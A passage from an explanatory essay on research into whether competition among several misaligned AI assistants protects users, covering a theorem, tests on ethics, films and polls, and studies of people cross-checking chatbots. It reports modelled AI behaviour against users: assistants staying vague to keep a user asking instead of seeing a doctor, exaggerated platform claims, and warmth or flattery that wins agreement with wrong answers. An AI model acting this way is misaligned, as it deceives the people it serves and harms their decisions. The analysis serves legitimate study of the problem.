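A user who chooses imperfectly gets a weaker guarantee. She picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is how good the option looks to her and λ is how reliably she picks the better-looking option. With λ = 10, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one option as another that looks 0.1 worse. She loses at most ln(n)/λ through her mistakes, where n is the number of options, or 0.11 with three options. She also has to tell every assistant honestly how good each option looks to her, and the perfect assistant only has to teach her roughly what each option is worth.

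The full bound for this user depends on the length of the conversations and is extremely loose. With three options, the paper's formula requires about 900 trillion rounds to bring her estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 99% probability. Real conversations may reach that accuracy far sooner, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for a chat of ten messages.

A user who tests all the assistants and then relies on the best one also loses at most 2ε, and the proof for this case needs no extra assumption about what she could learn. A company that offered her the perfect assistant's behaviour would win her as a user, so if she were doing badly, at least one company would gain by offering it. An employer is in a similar position when it tries several products and signs a contract with one. The user never cross-checks an answer, but competition still protects her because the companies know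 that she compared them before choosing.

### Tests on ethics, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of misaligned models can come close to a person's goals. GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user, scoring 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 slightly different assistants. The best weighted mixture had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single assistant's. On film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the error was about 75% lower.

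Those percentages are for squared errors, whereas ε is an unsquared difference. Without squaring, the typical error fell by about 30% for ethics and by half for films. A simple average of all the assistants did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single assistant. The best mixtures used only about 18 of the 100 assistants for ethics and 26 for films.

The third test used real people's answers to opinion polls and nine language models. Mixtures of models again matched individuals better than any one model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

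The theorem depends on the worst error over all actions and states, which can be large even when the average error is low. The tests measured opinions and tastes, not what companies earn from a user's choices. The differences among one hundred rewordings for one model are also more or less random, which makes them the easiest kind to average out.

Even random errors can take many companies to average out. Suppose every company aims at exactly the user's goal and errs independently of the others. With five options and ten possible situations, the paper's formula requires about 380 companies for a 95% chance that a simple average has an ε of at most 0.1. Well-chosen weights would lower that number, but shared mistakes, which many rival models make, would raise it.

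The researchers also calculated equilibria for small invented markets and one based on film ratings, with up to six companies. The user never did worse than the theorem allows and usually did better, which suggests that the bound is conservative. Adding a second company to a monopoly helped her considerably in most cases. However, these calculations assume that companies behave as the theory describes.

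### Rival interests cancel and shared ones don't

The drug companies' interests exactly cancel only because the patient must take one of the drugs. If she could also take none, all three companies would share an interest in her taking a drug. The average would add 0.1 to every drug and nothing to taking none, and ε would be 0.05.

An interest in engagement can be shared in the same way. Suppose the bookkeeper has had headaches for weeks and can either ask the assistant again or see a doctor. All three companies value another conversation at 0.2 more than it is worth to her. Every average with weights that add up to 1 keeps the whole 0.2, and adding more companies with the same interest doesn't help. The constant *c* moves both options together, so the best correction subtracts 0.1 from each. Asking again is then 0.1 too high and the doctor 0.1 too low, which makes ε 0.1. The theorem allows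 her to lose up to 0.2, the full size of the bias. (The paper also permits weights with a smaller total, but these shrink the differences that matter to her along with the bias.)

Her actual loss may be smaller. Suppose she needs a doctor 40% of the time, and going is then worth 0.15 more to her than asking again. The rest of the time, asking again is worth 0.15 more. If the assistants give her no useful information, she always asks again and loses 0.06 on average compared with knowing whether she needs a doctor. The companies prefer this outcome because their extra 0.2 outweighs the 0.15 even when she needs a doctor. If all three assistants stay vague, none gains by giving her useful information, so this is an equilibrium.

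If seeing a doctor were worth 0.5 more when she needed one, the companies would also want her to go, and each would gain by telling her. In this model, the companies' shared interest in engagement therefore harms users in lower-stakes decisions, which may be most of the decisions people take to a chatbot.

The companies in the theorem care about what the user does, not about whose assistant she consulted, so income from use has to be modeled by counting her return to an assistant as one of her actions. The result then depends on whether a company gains when she uses any chatbot or only its own. Suppose each of the three companies gains 0.2 only when she returns to its own assistant. The average of their payoffs then rises by 0.067 for each of the three ways she can ask again, and ε is 0.033. With ten companies, ε is 0.01. Averaging mostly cancels the companies' interest in winning her from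 one another, but it doesn't cancel an interest in her general habit of asking chatbots.

### What the user has to know

In all three results, the user knows how each assistant behaves, including how often it distorts the truth, but real users have to find this out. Among the people Pyo and colleagues interviewed, one followed AI researchers' recommendations on LinkedIn, and another looked only at technical benchmarks. Such sources can show which model is more capable, but may not show whose interests it serves. Three participants sometimes blamed their own prompts for a disappointing answer, which makes it harder to learn when an assistant is at fault.

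*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* models platforms that earn more when users choose them and value what they get. Each platform describes its own offer, and users learn the offer's real value only by trying it. If nobody keeps track of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match. The claims are then useless, and users do no better than if they chose at random.

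Keeping a record of each platform's exaggeration helps, but the number of trials a user needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In one of the paper's examples, a user leaves a platform worth 0.5 to her for a market of ten platforms. One is worth 1, one is her old platform, and the other eight are worth nothing, but all ten claim the maximum. Over her first five choices she averages at most 0.3, which is less than she had before, even though the market includes a platform twice as good as her old one.

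In simulations based on Amazon data, keeping such records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform. In a fully synthetic market, they did better. Most people who use several chatbots use two or three, so they have less to learn than a user with ten platforms. But they can learn only when they find out how good the advice was, and the bookkeeper may never find out whether she should have seen a doctor sooner.

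### Behaviour and goals that stay fixed

The theorem also assumes that companies commit to a fixed behaviour before the user responds. This reasonably describes a model whose settings don't change after release, but companies can replace the model within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A user who tests several assistants and then settles on one is the most exposed to such a change, especially if her stored history makes it hard to leave. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of theoretical model may fit less well as AI agents come to remember more and change over time.

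Companies may also fail to find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that, with several advisers, computing even one adviser's best response is intractable in general. Companies that experiment with new versions may improve their products without ever reaching the equilibrium the theorem describes.

The hardest assumption to relax is that the user's goal, *u*, stays the same throughout. In the example of choosing between asking again and seeing a doctor, suppose that after a year of pleasant conversations, the bookkeeper values another conversation 0.2 more than she used to. The companies' goals now match hers, and ε falls from 0.1 to zero. The market serves her perfectly by the theorem's standard, but measured by what she wanted a year ago, she loses 0.15 every time she needs a doctor and asks the assistant instead.

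Comparing assistants doesn't help the user once her goal has changed, because she compares them by her new goal. The proof relies on her moving to any company that offers the perfect assistant's behaviour, but a company that offered what was best by her old goal would no longer attract her. If competing companies also gain by changing people's tastes, as in some of the earlier models, competition could change her goal while misalignment, as the theorem measures it, fell.

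Better information can at least partly make up for users' ignorance, and rules on updates could make companies' behaviour more stable. But when a user's goal changes, ε has no definite value until someone decides whether to judge the outcome by the old goal or the new one. The old goal isn't always the right standard, since people also come to want new things for good reasons.

### Adding companies with other interests

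Collina and colleagues don't discuss engagement, but they would probably recommend a more diverse set of companies as the remedy for a shared interest. The more the companies' goals differ, the more averages are available. Suppose a fourth assistant earns its money from users' health and gains nothing from extra conversations. Putting all the weight on that company makes ε zero. It gains by telling the bookkeeper when she needs a doctor, so the others can't keep her uninformed by staying vague. A biased newcomer could also help. If a clinic's assistant overvalued a doctor's visit by 0.2, putting half the weight on the clinic and half on the others would cancel both biases for this choice.

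The follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), supports this reply. It extends the theorem to many users with different goals and proves that only some of the companies have to satisfy the alignment condition. Other companies, whatever their interests, can enter the market without weakening the guarantee. The result requires companies to be able to offer each user a different version of their model.

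Without such personalization, the guarantee can fail completely. To adapt the paper's counterexample, suppose one company gains a little when tenants know their rights and a lot when landlords don't know theirs. Its rival gains a little when landlords know their rights and a lot when tenants don't. If each can offer only one public model, both keep quiet, because informing the group they want to help would also inform the group they want to keep ignorant. If they can personalize, the first company informs the tenants and its rival informs the landlords.

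Personalization protects users in this model because their goals are fixed. Outside the model, a company could use the same knowledge of its users to change what they want, or to find the few who reward harmful answers.

The follow-up also uses the opinion polls again, with demographic groups as the users. Adding models again improved the match, but some groups were harder to match than others. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest. A market that looks diverse on average can therefore protect some people less than others.

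Assistants built on different models don't necessarily come from companies with different interests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers' models can reach similar overall performance while keeping distinct strengths. One might be better at code and another at prose, while both companies gain from heavier use. Companies do have different sources of income, though, so the market already has some of the variety in interests needed for consulting several assistants to protect the user.

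In the theorem, a company that is paid for results benefits whenever the user acts well, even if she took a rival's advice. A real company also needs customers to survive, and they might leave a plain-spoken assistant because they mistake its lack of flattery for bias. It also needs a measure of results that its own conversations can't distort. If it surveys users' satisfaction, it could be paid for changing what satisfies them.

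### Whether people who cross-check decide better

The theorem describes a user who compares assistants almost perfectly. What ordinary people gain from a second opinion depends largely on whether the advisers make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. With five such advisers, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, all of these figures are 70%.

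Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people. Participants read a profile and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime, or would want a second date. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate, and made a final choice. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones didn't improve it further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

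These advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same data, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and they had no commercial interest in the answer. The experiment supports asking a second or third assistant, but also being careful when they all agree, because rival chatbots often share errors.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday use in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could check its answers anywhere they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Because participants chose whether to check, the difference may simply be that more careful or knowledgeable people were more likely to ask a second AI.

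Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. How much they trusted chatbots beforehand explained this better than any feature of the answers. If this pattern holds more widely, it could be good for users, because in Cheng and Reshidi's model, people who check everything give a company no reason to agree with them. But Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which people failed to check results that fitted their beliefs.

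When a chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral, even though they were free to check its answers. If companies compete by making their assistants warmer, they could weaken the checking that is supposed to keep them honest.

Users can also ask another model to make the comparison, like the participant in Pyo and colleagues' study who set Claude and ChatGPT against each other. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), this may not replace a person's own judgement. In one of its tests, being shown a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

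The questions in these experiments had right answers. If two assistants disagree about whether the bookkeeper should forgive her client, there is no agreed answer to check them against, and her view of which one is right may depend on which has already influenced her. The protection in the theorem also depends on users moving to the assistant that serves them best. The experiments ended once people had answered, so they can't show whether people do this.
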